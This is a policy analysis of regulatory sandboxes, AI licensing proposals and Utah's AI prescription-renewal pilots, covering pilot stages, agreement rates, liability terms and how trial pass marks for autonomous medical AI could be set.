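Britain plans to use the fourth form, a sandbox that modifies the rule. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology proposed an AI Growth Lab that would give selected products temporary exemptions from rules that hinder them. An Act of Parliament would let ministers create sandboxes, each for one kind of innovation. Ministers would make regulations relaxing particular rules for each sandbox. Each company would receive a licence with its own limits, safeguards and monitoring. The lab could end a pilot at any time, and people harmed by a product would keep their usual right to compensation.

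The proposal has examples of both kinds of exemption. For planning permission, the department accepts that a person must decide, and would test AI that helps with work such as environmental assessments. For X-rays and CT scans, it would test software that reads scans on its own, which the radiation rules forbid. The department thinks over-stretched clinicians should not have to double-check a properly validated model that matches or beats human accuracy.

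The UK has a shortage of radiologists. In the past year, nearly 750,000 imaging cases in the health service went more than four weeks without a report, 31% more than the year before, according to *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), the UK government's summary of its planned laws. Demand for scans is rising by about 7% a year and the radiology workforce by about 3.9%. If both continue for five years, each radiologist will have about 16% more scans to read than now. The notes also state that AI does better than 78% to 90% of radiologists on "certain prediction tasks". Because this compares AI with individual radiologists, it is only weak evidence of whether AI could safely clear normal scans in a hospital, where colleagues catch one another's mistakes.

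The department also promised "red lines", rules that no sandbox could change. It intended these to include consumer protection, safety provisions, fundamental rights, workers' protections and intellectual property. But the radiation rules are safety provisions, so a red line against changing any safety provision would rule out the department's own example. The plan makes sense only if the red line protects a level of safety and lets ministers change how it is reached. Somebody then has to judge whether software alone is as safe as software with a radiologist, which is what the dispute is about.

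Earl Russell, a Liberal Democrat, asked in the House of Lords in March 2026 whether safety obligations would be among the rules that a sandbox could never modify. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that the lab would have safeguards. The briefing notes published in May include a promise of trials with protections for "consumers, workers and human rights", but this list does not name patient safety separately.

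Who runs the lab could matter as much as the red lines. The department offered a choice between a central government lab that would supervise pilots in every sector, with advice from the regulators, and a lead regulator for each sandbox. It expected a central lab to be better at anticipating new kinds of AI, and a regulator to be better where expertise in the rules matters most, as it does in reading scans. Because a central lab's main purpose would be economic growth, it might be slower to stop a pilot that saved money but missed a few tumours.

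The department supports its case by citing the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which reports that sandboxes can bring products to market 40% faster and increase the investment companies attract 6.6 times. But regulators choose which companies to admit and probably choose promising ones, so sandboxes may account for only part of these gains. Neither figure measures whether customers were better off.

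### The advisory lab and the Regulating for Growth Bill

The government has so far opened only an advisory version. This lab, announced on 8 June 2026 in *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*, brings together three regulators of lawyers and conveyancers (who handle property sales) with the data protection regulator to help companies understand the existing rules. Legal requirements stay the same, and taking part does not count as approval. Applications opened on 3 August, according to the government's page for applicants, *Advisory AI Growth Lab* (2026). The lab can explain to a company why its software may not do work reserved for solicitors, but it can't lift that restriction. It may still reveal that some supposed barriers do not exist, and the government hopes it will identify unintended barriers in the regulators' own rules.

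The power to modify rules depends on the Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced with the King's Speech on 13 May 2026. The bill would create sandbox powers for the whole economy, including medicines, autonomous ships and AI. Under the plan published in July, companies could apply to join a sandbox only after someone had identified the law that stands in the way and ministers had legislated for the sandbox. Scan reading would therefore need at least two rounds of legislation before the first hospital could start a trial.

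HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), a press release of 7 September, promises that the powers will be ready to use in 2027. It mentions medical treatments and delivery robots but not AI that reads scans. Until the bill becomes law, the radiation rules apply in full.

The bill's most contested provision would let the government make a change permanent quickly after a successful trial, without a new Act. Powers that let ministers amend Acts of Parliament through regulations are known in Britain as Henry VIII powers. Chris Carr, who spent three years working on proposals for a different bill to reform regulators, writes in *The Regulating For Growth Bill* (2026) that this sounds like "the mother of all Henry VIII powers" and hopes it is. Carr argues that Parliament has too little time to keep laws up to date. Electric scooters, for example, are still illegal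 on public roads, years after ministers proposed a bill to deal with them. Carr also warns that the House of Lords committee that examines such powers got those in a 2025 product safety law narrowed.

Acting quickly also has a practical benefit. A hospital that had relied on software for two years would need radiologists it no longer employed if the old rule suddenly returned. But a permanent change would, in the department's words, enable "all businesses in the UK to deploy proven AI", and twelve months of good results from one company's scan reader in closely supervised hospitals are little evidence of how a cheaper rival would perform without that supervision. The permanent rule should therefore require each new product to pass the same test as the first.

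### Licensing the AI as a provider

A state could license the AI instead of lifting a rule that reserves work for licensed people. *The AI Medical Services Act*, a model bill by the Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, shows in detail how this might work. The licence would go to the company that runs the system, so that a patient could sue the company and a board could discipline it.

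The bill would create three classes of licence. Class A covers clinical services that do not depend on FDA clearance, and Class B covers products the FDA has cleared or approved for the use in question. Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring that involve no diagnosis. Each licence also carries a level of autonomy based on what the AI does and how urgent the patient's condition is.

| What the AI does | Preventive care | Chronic or non-critical condition | Critical or urgent condition |
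|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests an action | No licence | No licence | Level L1, if people rely on it in place of their own judgement |
| Acts while a clinician supervises | No licence, unless it orders drugs, tests or devices (L2) | Level L2 | Level L2 |
| Acts alone | Level L3 | Level L3 | Level L3 |

An AI that advised the blood-pressure patient's doctor would need no licence. One that issued the renewal under a doctor's supervision would need an L2 licence, and one that worked alone would need an L3 licence. With either licence, an AI could prescribe anything except controlled drugs such as opioids.

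Every company would start with a provisional licence for up to two years. During that time, the board could limit the number of patients, the area or the conditions treated, or require physicians to review a set number of cases. To work alone or get a full licence, the AI would have to do at least as well as a "reasonably prudent" human provider in the same specialty. The bill does not specify whether that provider has AI advice, so the board could choose the easier comparison with an unaided doctor.

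The conditions on licence holders meet several of the concerns about accountability. A company would need malpractice insurance like a specialist's (the bill's example is $1 million per case), a bond of at least $50,000, a medical director and a plan for closing down. It would have to keep every version of its system for two years so that investigators could replay a decision. However, the bill would cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period, except for gross negligence or worse. The medical director's title alone would not create liability for what the system does. That is reasonable for someone who never sees the patients, but it weakens the director's personal reason to stop a faulty system.

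The voting rules favour looser regulation. The governor would appoint all eleven members of the board and could dismiss them at will, and only one seat is reserved for a physician. A rule that restricts what licensed AI may do would need a two-thirds vote (eight members) and written findings that it is the least restrictive way to deal with a proven risk to patients. Other rules need only a majority of the members present, so four members could pass a rule when six attend. Cicero defends the two-thirds vote as protection against doctors who want to keep out competitors. This is a real danger on boards that doctors dominate, but they could dominate this one only if the governor also gave them several of the other seats. The board could still suspend a single company's licence by ordinary vote.

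The bill's 90-day deadline also favours approval. The board would have 30 days to check that an application is complete and 90 more to decide, with a further 30 if the company's data collection needs an ethics review. If the board missed the deadline, the company would automatically receive a provisional licence for up to 90 days, after swearing that it met the minimum requirements. The bill requires the board to meet only four times a year, so a busy board might have one meeting to judge a system that could treat thousands of people. If a missed deadline instead led to an automatic refusal that the company could take straight to court, applicants would still be protected from an agency that avoids blame by never answering, and patients would not be exposed to a system nobody had finished examining.

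The bill could also conflict with other laws. It stops other licensing boards from restricting licensed AI, but a state with a therapy statute like the one in Illinois would be wise to amend that statute too. Class A depends on the theory that an AI medical service is professional practice, which states regulate, rather than a device, which the FDA regulates. Cicero compares such a service with tests that a laboratory develops for its own use. A federal court in Texas gave that comparison some support in March 2025 when it struck down the FDA's attempt to regulate those tests as devices. However, laboratory staff carry out the tests, whereas software performs the AI service, and a company may sell the same software in many states. The bill does not authorise anything that the federal device law expressly forbids.

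Eric Bressman and colleagues argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (*JAMA Internal Medicine*, 2025) that device regulation suits software with one narrow purpose, but that systems able to take on much of a clinician's work need something closer to the way states license clinicians. New clinicians must demonstrate competence, practise under supervision and stay within a defined scope, and they can be disciplined afterwards. Software could go through similar steps.

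Two steps in licensing, the exam and discipline, carry over badly to AI systems. A licensing exam tests a sample of a person's knowledge and relies on the assumption that someone who passes also has ordinary good sense. That assumption does not hold for a system that can answer specialist questions and then misread a photograph of a pill bottle. A board can discipline a doctor by suspending them and asking colleagues to take over the appointments, but if it suspended a renewal system with a million patients, they might all need a doctor in the same month. Boards would hesitate to do this, so a licence should limit how many patients depend on one system.

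Federal law adds an obstacle for prescribing, because pharmacies may dispense prescription-only medicines only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law", and it is unclear whether software could be one. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill that Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would let AI count as a practitioner if the state had authorised it by statute to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the AI. The bill would therefore not by itself let any AI prescribe. Combined with Cicero's model, it would clearly cover Class B systems, but the status of Class A systems, which need no FDA clearance, would remain uncertain.

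### Sandboxes in the EU and in Congress

The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up AI sandboxes, but these relax the rules much less than the British ones would. Under Article 57, companies that follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines for breaking the AI Act. They also avoid fines under other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws took part in the supervision and gave guidance on them. Companies remain liable for any harm to third parties, and the authority can suspend the testing. Afterwards, they receive a report that they can use as evidence when they seek approval for the product.

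This promise not to fine does not change the rules, so a German or Italian law that reserves prescribing for doctors would apply inside the sandbox as it does outside.

Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose to develop AI that serves a substantial public interest, such as detecting disease. The processing must not lead to decisions affecting the people whose data is used. A company could train a renewal system on old patient records under Article 59, but it would need another legal basis before the system decided anything about those patients.

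Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies ask the White House science office to have federal agencies waive or modify regulations that hinder an AI product. A waiver would last two years and could be renewed for up to ten years in total. Agencies would have 90 days to respond, and the office would treat silence as no objection, much as under Cicero's deadline. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, objects in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse for Unfettered Deregulation* that the bill would create an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation.

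The objection has some force because one application could cover rules on workplaces, banking or medicine that have little to do with AI. But the bill would affect the decisions that states reserve to people less than either side's language suggests. It concerns federal regulations, and almost all the laws that require a licensed doctor or therapist are state laws. A company could get waivers from several federal agencies and still be practising medicine without a licence.

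### California's pilots for new health roles

Governments were suspending limits on professional practice for trials long before AI. Since 1972, California's Health Workforce Pilot Projects Program has let health workers do things outside their legal scope of practice while researchers measure the results. The legislature then decides whether to change the licensing law. A state agency must approve each project, and trainees work under supervision.

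A California project tested whether nurse practitioners, nurse-midwives and physician assistants could safely perform early abortions by aspiration, which state law then reserved for doctors. Tracy Weitz and colleagues reported the results in *Safety of Aspiration Abortion Performed by Nurse Practitioners, Certified Nurse Midwives, and Physician Assistants Under a California Legal Waiver* (2013). Among 11,487 procedures, complications followed 1.8% of those by the newly trained clinicians and 0.9% of those by doctors. Nearly all were minor, and the difference was within the 2-percentage-point margin the researchers had set in advance. In 2013 the legislature permanently opened the procedure to these professions.

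Those clinicians would have failed Cicero's standard of matching or exceeding people, since their complication rate was twice the doctors'. The legislature accepted a small increase in minor complications in return for easier access. A regulator could reasonably do the same for AI, provided that it sets the acceptable difference before seeing the results.

The project took about six years from its first procedures to the change in the law. An AI company may replace its model several times over that period, whereas a nurse's training remains useful for decades. A permanent law based on an AI pilot would therefore have to set the test that future versions must pass, because the version in the pilot would probably no longer be in use.

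California's programme could not authorise software to act alone, because its trainees are people, but it might be able to test an AI-assisted role. For example, pharmacists could renew stable patients' blood-pressure prescriptions with AI advice while doctors supervised and researchers compared the results with ordinary renewals. If the pharmacists did well, the legislature could change their scope of practice without having to decide whether a machine can hold a licence.

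## Utah's AI prescribing pilots

In January 2026 Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the United States in which an AI system helps decide whether to renew prescriptions, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The system's owner, Doctronic, is a start-up that offers a free health chatbot and $39 video visits with doctors. A patient who needs more blood-pressure tablets, for example, can ask Doctronic to renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The fee was $4 when the service opened, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Doctors approve every renewal at first, and the state plans to phase out this review. Four more companies have since signed agreements for similar work.

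### Who must agree

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) lets the office sign regulatory mitigation agreements, which are promises not to enforce named rules. The head of the agency that enforces the rule must also sign. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. The Utah Medical Licensing Board, most of whose members are doctors, advises the division but has no vote.

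A company must show that it has the skill and money to run the test, that it can monitor the risks, and that the test is suitably small. It must also show "potential substantial consumer benefits that may outweigh identified risks". It does not have to show that its AI decides as well as a doctor. That is reasonable for a scheme meant to gather evidence, but it makes patients' safety depend heavily on supervision. The Act requires the office to audit each company regularly and allows the office to end an agreement at any time, for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice by 12 months.

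### What Utah agreed not to enforce

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the final contract, despite its title. Doctronic's chief executive and the heads of the office and the division signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025. It lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals of Utah residents' existing prescriptions, and the division will not treat this as unlicensed practice.

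The division also relaxed its rules on remote care. For example, the AI does not have to keep medical records that the patient can see, although Doctronic promised to log every step of each decision for later review.

Under another concession, the division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor over a renewal if the doctor is only its named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which assures the public that a licensed physician's name is on every AI-generated prescription and that the licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched". An injured patient could still sue the doctor. But once renewals go out before any doctor has seen them, the named doctor will have little reason to fear losing their licence. The agreement could instead have made that doctor answerable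 to the division for supervising the system.

Laws on privacy, data security and disclosure still apply in full. If the AI harms a patient, the patient can sue Doctronic, and so can any state body other than the division. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the office. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at will, and the division can then enforce the licensing law again.

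The AI may renew only the 192 medicines on an attached list. They include common blood-pressure tablets such as amlodipine and lisinopril, as well as statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. Doctronic left out controlled drugs and injections, but the original list included apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots and can cause dangerous bleeding, and flecainide, which treats an irregular heartbeat.

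### Three stages of review

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic then checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that holds records of the medicines patients have collected. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. It approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines, and refers the patient to a doctor if they are complicated or contradictory. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

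The agreement sets out three stages:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals straight to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The agreement names benchmarks for each stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor, and how satisfied patients are. It gives no figures for them, so it is unclear whether doctors agreeing with the AI 80% of the time would be enough to move to the next stage. One benchmark, the share of requests that the AI approves, could reward a system for being less careful.

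The office has since changed the first threshold. Each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own, and the office's approval, before it can move to the second stage. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the AI can work ahead of them on the whole list. This is an improvement, because doctors learn little about how the system handles blood thinners from 250 sound renewals of statins.

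Doctors would be slow to catch rare mistakes in the third stage. Suppose the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and gets two of them dangerously wrong. Doctors who reviewed a random 5% would need nearly seven months to have a 50% chance of seeing one of these mistakes. Complaints or questions from pharmacists might expose one sooner.

### The first results

Doctronic's application relied on a study, co-written by its two founders, of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. But urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, so the study is a poor guide to whether a patient should keep taking a tablet for another 90 days. One of the founders, Adam Oskowitz, told Politico that the AI was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", which neither the study nor the pilot has shown.

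In May 2026 the office published a data sheet on the first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI proposed renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those proposals. For the other 9% of proposals, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

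| Outcome | Of every 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI proposed renewal, doctor agreed | About 66 |
| AI proposed renewal, doctor wanted more information | About 6 |
| AI referred the patient, doctor agreed | About 19 |
| AI referred the patient, doctor thought it overcautious | About 9 |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports a higher figure, 97%, which is the share of proposed renewals that either the first or a second doctor found appropriate. The second doctor apparently looked only at cases the first had questioned, so this extra review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it.

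The reviewers were all Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each request using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a recent fall, the doctor might not have known to ask either. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If doctors had reviewed 100 proposed renewals, a result of 91% would be compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. The American College of Physicians told the medical board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool is safe to use independently.

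Doctronic and the state responded differently to the overcautious referrals. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more, while the office welcomed the caution and wrote that it was not rushing to reduce it. The agreement does not require a retuned system to start again at the first stage, so agreement rates from the old version could help to qualify a less cautious one.

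The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents in an update after about three months. Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most in cases where doctors disagreed with the AI. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thinks these are unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, such as whether patients miss fewer doses. Serious incidents would be unlikely while a doctor approves every renewal, so their absence is little evidence about the safety of the later stages.

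### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The members argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust the dose if necessary and check that the medicine still works. They warned that without this, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

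The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), the heads of the division and the office replied that doctors were reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had vetted the plan and the AI must ask about side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works. They also objected that the board members had written their letter outside a public meeting, against the intent of the state's open meetings law.

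The reply is convincing about the first stage but much weaker against the board's main objection, which applies chiefly to the later stages, when patients will start their tablets before a doctor has looked at the request. The board also had good reason to complain about the process. Doctronic had presented the pilot in its application as a chance for the board to learn and shape policy, yet nobody told the board until the service was running.

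Public Citizen (2026), a national consumer group, backed the call for suspension in May. It warned that doctors who review many AI decisions face pressure to approve them quickly, and it wanted companies to document when clinicians override the AI. It also argued that the office should defer to the board on medical questions. A state that wants to test AI in medicine should hear the board's advice before it signs an agreement, but the board should not have a veto, because doctors could then block any test that threatened their own work.

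Utah has since moved in that direction, and the board now has an AI working group that comments on proposals before the office approves them. In a presentation to the board, *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*, the office asked for help with about 40 new proposals and listed some of its outside advisers, including Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who had publicly criticised the Doctronic agreement.

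### Renewing without the full health record

Doctronic can see which medicines a patient has collected, but it does not routinely see the patient's health record. It may therefore miss declining kidney function, a pregnancy the patient has not mentioned, or a hospital's decision to stop a medicine. In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three responses:

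- let the AI renew only if Doctronic can retrieve the record or the patient accepts a free video visit;
- recommend the record or the visit, and ask patients who decline for their reasons;
- change nothing.

The office chose the second. It argued that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. It also pointed out that other renewals are often made with little information. Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill, such as 30 days' worth, without the prescriber's approval. The office conceded that this comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and because past records matter most in long-term illness.

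Under the strict option, a patient with no regular doctor could have taken the free video visit. The rule would therefore have excluded only people whose records Doctronic could not get and who also refused the visit, which weakens the argument about access.

The office's other main argument was that the drug list already leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo proposes that patients on the anti-clotting drugs apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel should have current laboratory results on file before each release. It also proposes a blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure. The office could have required the health record for these medicines and only recommended it for the others.

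The memo also proposed removing flecainide. The office has since removed it and a headache medicine containing the sedative butalbital, which leaves 190 medicines.

### Liability and federal law

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026), Mello credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards but, according to TechTarget, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its AI injures patients. She also warned of "scope creep", in which a company substantially changes a tool after approval without the same scrutiny.

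Doctronic's terms of service showed that the first worry was justified. The office's memo quotes a clause under which the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Another clause capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, so a patient who paid only the $4 renewal fee could normally recover no more than $200. These terms could have made the right to sue, which the state had preserved, almost worthless. The office asked Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the cap. Its FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that they must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

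In the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen doubt that Utah's renewal pilot is lawful. They accept that AI renewals may help in narrow circumstances, according to the University of Illinois College of Law's *Is Utah's first-in-the-nation pilot program allowing AI to renew prescriptions legal*. Gerke told the Illinois News Bureau that the pilot might violate federal law and that its future depends on the FDA.

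Utah can waive only its own rules. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The later stages would therefore depend on a written promise from Utah and an FDA position that a new commissioner could reverse. Naming a licensed physician on each renewal may help meet the federal requirement that prescriptions come from a licensed practitioner, but this is a weak argument if the physician never sees the request.

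The three scholars also ask whether the pilot targets a clinically meaningful problem, in a passage quoted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. Doctronic argues that many people miss doses because getting a prescription is a nuisance. Its chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that such friction, including the cost of medicines, accounts for about 30% of the problem. If so, faster renewals would not prevent most missed doses, but they could still help a patient who has run out of tablets and must wait weeks for an appointment.

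### The October 2026 agreements

In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. According to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026), one issues first prescriptions for acne, one refills prescriptions, and one creates care plans for pelvic floor therapy. August AI runs the refill pilot, which renews existing prescriptions, as Legion Health's earlier pilot did. Expect Fitness runs the pelvic floor pilot, assessing patients and giving them physical therapy exercises.

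Nolla Health's agreement gives AI the largest role, letting it diagnose acne and choose a treatment. The AI may prescribe only creams and other skin treatments, such as tretinoin and clindamycin. Built-in rules called hard stops make it block or refer certain patients, including anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
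| Task | Renews existing prescriptions | Diagnoses acne and writes first prescriptions |
| Medicines | 190, mostly for long-term conditions | A few skin treatments |
| First stage | One doctor reviews every renewal | Two doctors approve every prescription |
| Test for leaving the first stage | 250 prescriptions in the drug group, and benchmarks without published figures | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops over hundreds of cases |
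| Second stage | Doctors review every renewal afterwards | Doctors review prescriptions weekly afterwards |
| Third stage | Doctors review 5% to 10% a month | Doctors review at least 10% a month, plus every adverse event or disagreement |

Nolla's test is much better because the public can check whether the company passed. The ban on missed hard stops matters as much as the 95% agreement requirement, because a single prescription to a pregnant patient would keep doctors reviewing prescriptions however high the agreement rate. A severe adverse event would also return the system to full review by doctors.

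Whether Doctronic's first results would pass Nolla's test depends on how agreement is defined. Its 91% agreement rate would fail, but the 97% rate, which counts a second doctor's opinion, would pass. Nolla's use of a second doctor makes its test harder to pass, because both doctors must approve a prescription before it goes out.

Nolla's pilot makes the bigger decision and got the stricter terms, but its mistakes are likely to be less dangerous than Doctronic's. An unsuitable acne cream seldom does as much harm as a blood thinner renewed for someone who has started to bleed. Doctronic's renewals of the riskier medicines should have to pass a numerical test at least as strict as Nolla's.

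### Whether Doctronic's pilot continues

Doctronic was still in the first stage in August 2026. Its 12 months ended on 24 October, and the contract allows one extension, although the amended statute would now permit two. The office states in its FAQ that any continuation is its decision, and does not announce an extension there.

The first stage hardly needed an exemption, since a doctor approved every renewal. The agreement becomes essential only when the AI sends renewals to pharmacies before a doctor has seen them, and this had still not happened in the pilot ten months after Doctronic signed.

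Any decision to let it do so should wait for the outside evaluation that the office has begun. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that the wider programme would include outside evaluators. The office's FAQ describes them only as independent technical auditing firms and academic health organisations. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have "signed on" to the experiment, but that may not mean they are evaluating it. The office should publish the evaluators' names and who pays them, because the only agreement rates so far come from Doctronic's own doctors.

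## How an application could be reviewed

Suppose a company wants its software to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. Three hospitals take 60,000 chest X-rays a year at the request of family doctors. The software would report any X-ray it rated as clearly normal and pass the rest to a radiologist. The law requires a registered professional to report every X-ray, so the company needs an autonomous exemption. About 1 X-ray in 100 shows something serious, such as a probable lung cancer, and radiologists miss about 20% of these findings. These figures are hypothetical.

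An application for an assisted exemption could go through the same steps, with evidence about radiologists using the software rather than about the software alone.

### Filing and the burden of proof

US mammography rules already contain a procedure for requests like this one. *Quality Standards and Certification*, in the online US federal regulations (eCFR), lets the FDA approve an alternative to one of its quality standards if the alternative is "at least as effective". The applicant names the standard, describes the departure from it and proposes how long the alternative should last. The applicant must also provide data supporting the expected advantages and the claim that quality will be equal or better.

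The FDA must also find either that the alternative is too narrow to justify changing the standard for everyone, or that its health benefit is so great that waiting for an amendment would put people at unjustifiable risk. Other regulators could usefully copy this test, because it requires applicants to explain why the rule itself should not change instead. The X-ray company could explain this easily, since it is asking about one product in three hospitals.

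The mammography procedure also limits who may apply. Equipment makers can request alternatives only to the standards on equipment and its quality control. The requirement that a licensed physician interpret each mammogram is a personnel standard, so a clinic could request an alternative to it but a software company could not. There is good reason to make clinics apply, since they are accountable to their patients. But a small hospital might just forward the software company's documents, so a joint application from the hospitals and the company would be better.

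The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. If the company carries it, patients keep their radiologist, but some useful software never reaches them. If the regulator has to prove that the software is dangerous, an understaffed regulator will approve products it has barely examined. The company has the data and will earn the profits, so it should carry the burden when it first applies and at each renewal. The regulator should still count the harm of refusing an exemption. If patients now wait five weeks for a scan report, some with cancer start treatment late because of the rule.

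### The comparator and the pass mark

A fair test compares the X-ray software with the report patients get now, from one radiologist after the usual wait. The regulator also needs a more reliable answer to score both against, such as the verdict of several specialists who can see any later CT scan. If the radiologist's report were treated as the correct answer, the software could never score higher than the radiologist.

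The trial of IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, shows how to set a pass mark in advance. The system looked for more than mild damage to the retina. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes how ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes in 2017. Staff who had never photographed an eye had four hours of training, then took the pictures that the system assessed. Expert photographers took more detailed images of the same eyes. Three specialist readers graded these images by majority vote, without seeing the system's results.

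The researchers agreed on the pass marks after discussions with the FDA. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. The planners expected the system to reach at least 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

The system flagged 173 of the 198 people who had the disease. Its estimated sensitivity was 87.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81.8% to 91.2%, and its specificity was 90.7%. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its 85% goal. But the lower end of the interval is below 85%, so the trial showed that sensitivity was above 75%, not that it was above 85%. A regulator should therefore announce the minimum it requires for the lower end of the interval, because an estimate can exceed a target by chance.

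A mark of 75% would allow the system to miss a quarter of the people with the disease, but the alternative was often no examination, as fewer than half of Americans with diabetes had their eyes checked as often as recommended. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining the eye directly caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases by the same standard. No ophthalmologist examined these 900 people for comparison, so the trial cannot show that the system was better than an ophthalmologist.

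The trial also shows why a regulator should want results from ordinary clinics. An almost identical version of the system had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, ten points higher than in the trial. Photograph quality explained part of the difference.

Newer eye tests go through a similar procedure and score higher. According to *From X-Rays to AI*, the FDA requires clinical data on sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, which describe how often a positive or negative result is right. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports on a product called AEYE-DS, whose maker employs most of the researchers. In its main study, the product reached 93% sensitivity and 91% specificity, against goals of 82% and 87%. This time the lower ends of both confidence intervals, 83% and 88%, were also above the goals.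 In two smaller studies with a handheld camera, the lower ends for sensitivity were lower, at 79% and 80%.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also photographed about 20 people 12 times each to test whether the software gave consistent results. It gave the same result more than 99% of the time when one operator repeated the photographs, and 95% to 98% when different operators took them. In the main study, about 40% of the people it flagged did not have the disease. Specialists would have to examine all of them, and the X-ray company should have to report how many such unneeded examinations its own software would cause.

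Whether the X-ray software must match radiologists or beat them depends on what else it offers. If it would shorten a five-week wait, matching them is enough. The regulator must then set a margin in advance, for example that the software may miss at most two more serious findings per 100 than radiologists do, and the whole confidence interval for the difference must fall within that limit. If reports already arrive the next day, patients would gain nothing from software that only matched radiologists, and it would be reasonable to require better results. A stricter requirement means a larger trial, which big companies can afford more easily than small ones.

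### Evidence from someone other than the applicant

The company will usually pay for the evidence and choose the study's hospitals, patients and end date. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS, 2026), advising the UK government on its AI Growth Lab, warned that participants have a vested interest in relaxing the rules, which could bias the results. It wants applicants to commit in advance to a concrete evaluation plan that includes a statistical analysis, and to share what they learn.

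The maker of IDx-DR paid for the 2018 trial, but an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and held all images and results until it ended. These steps stop a company from adjusting its product after seeing early results, but not from picking clinics where the product is likely to do well.

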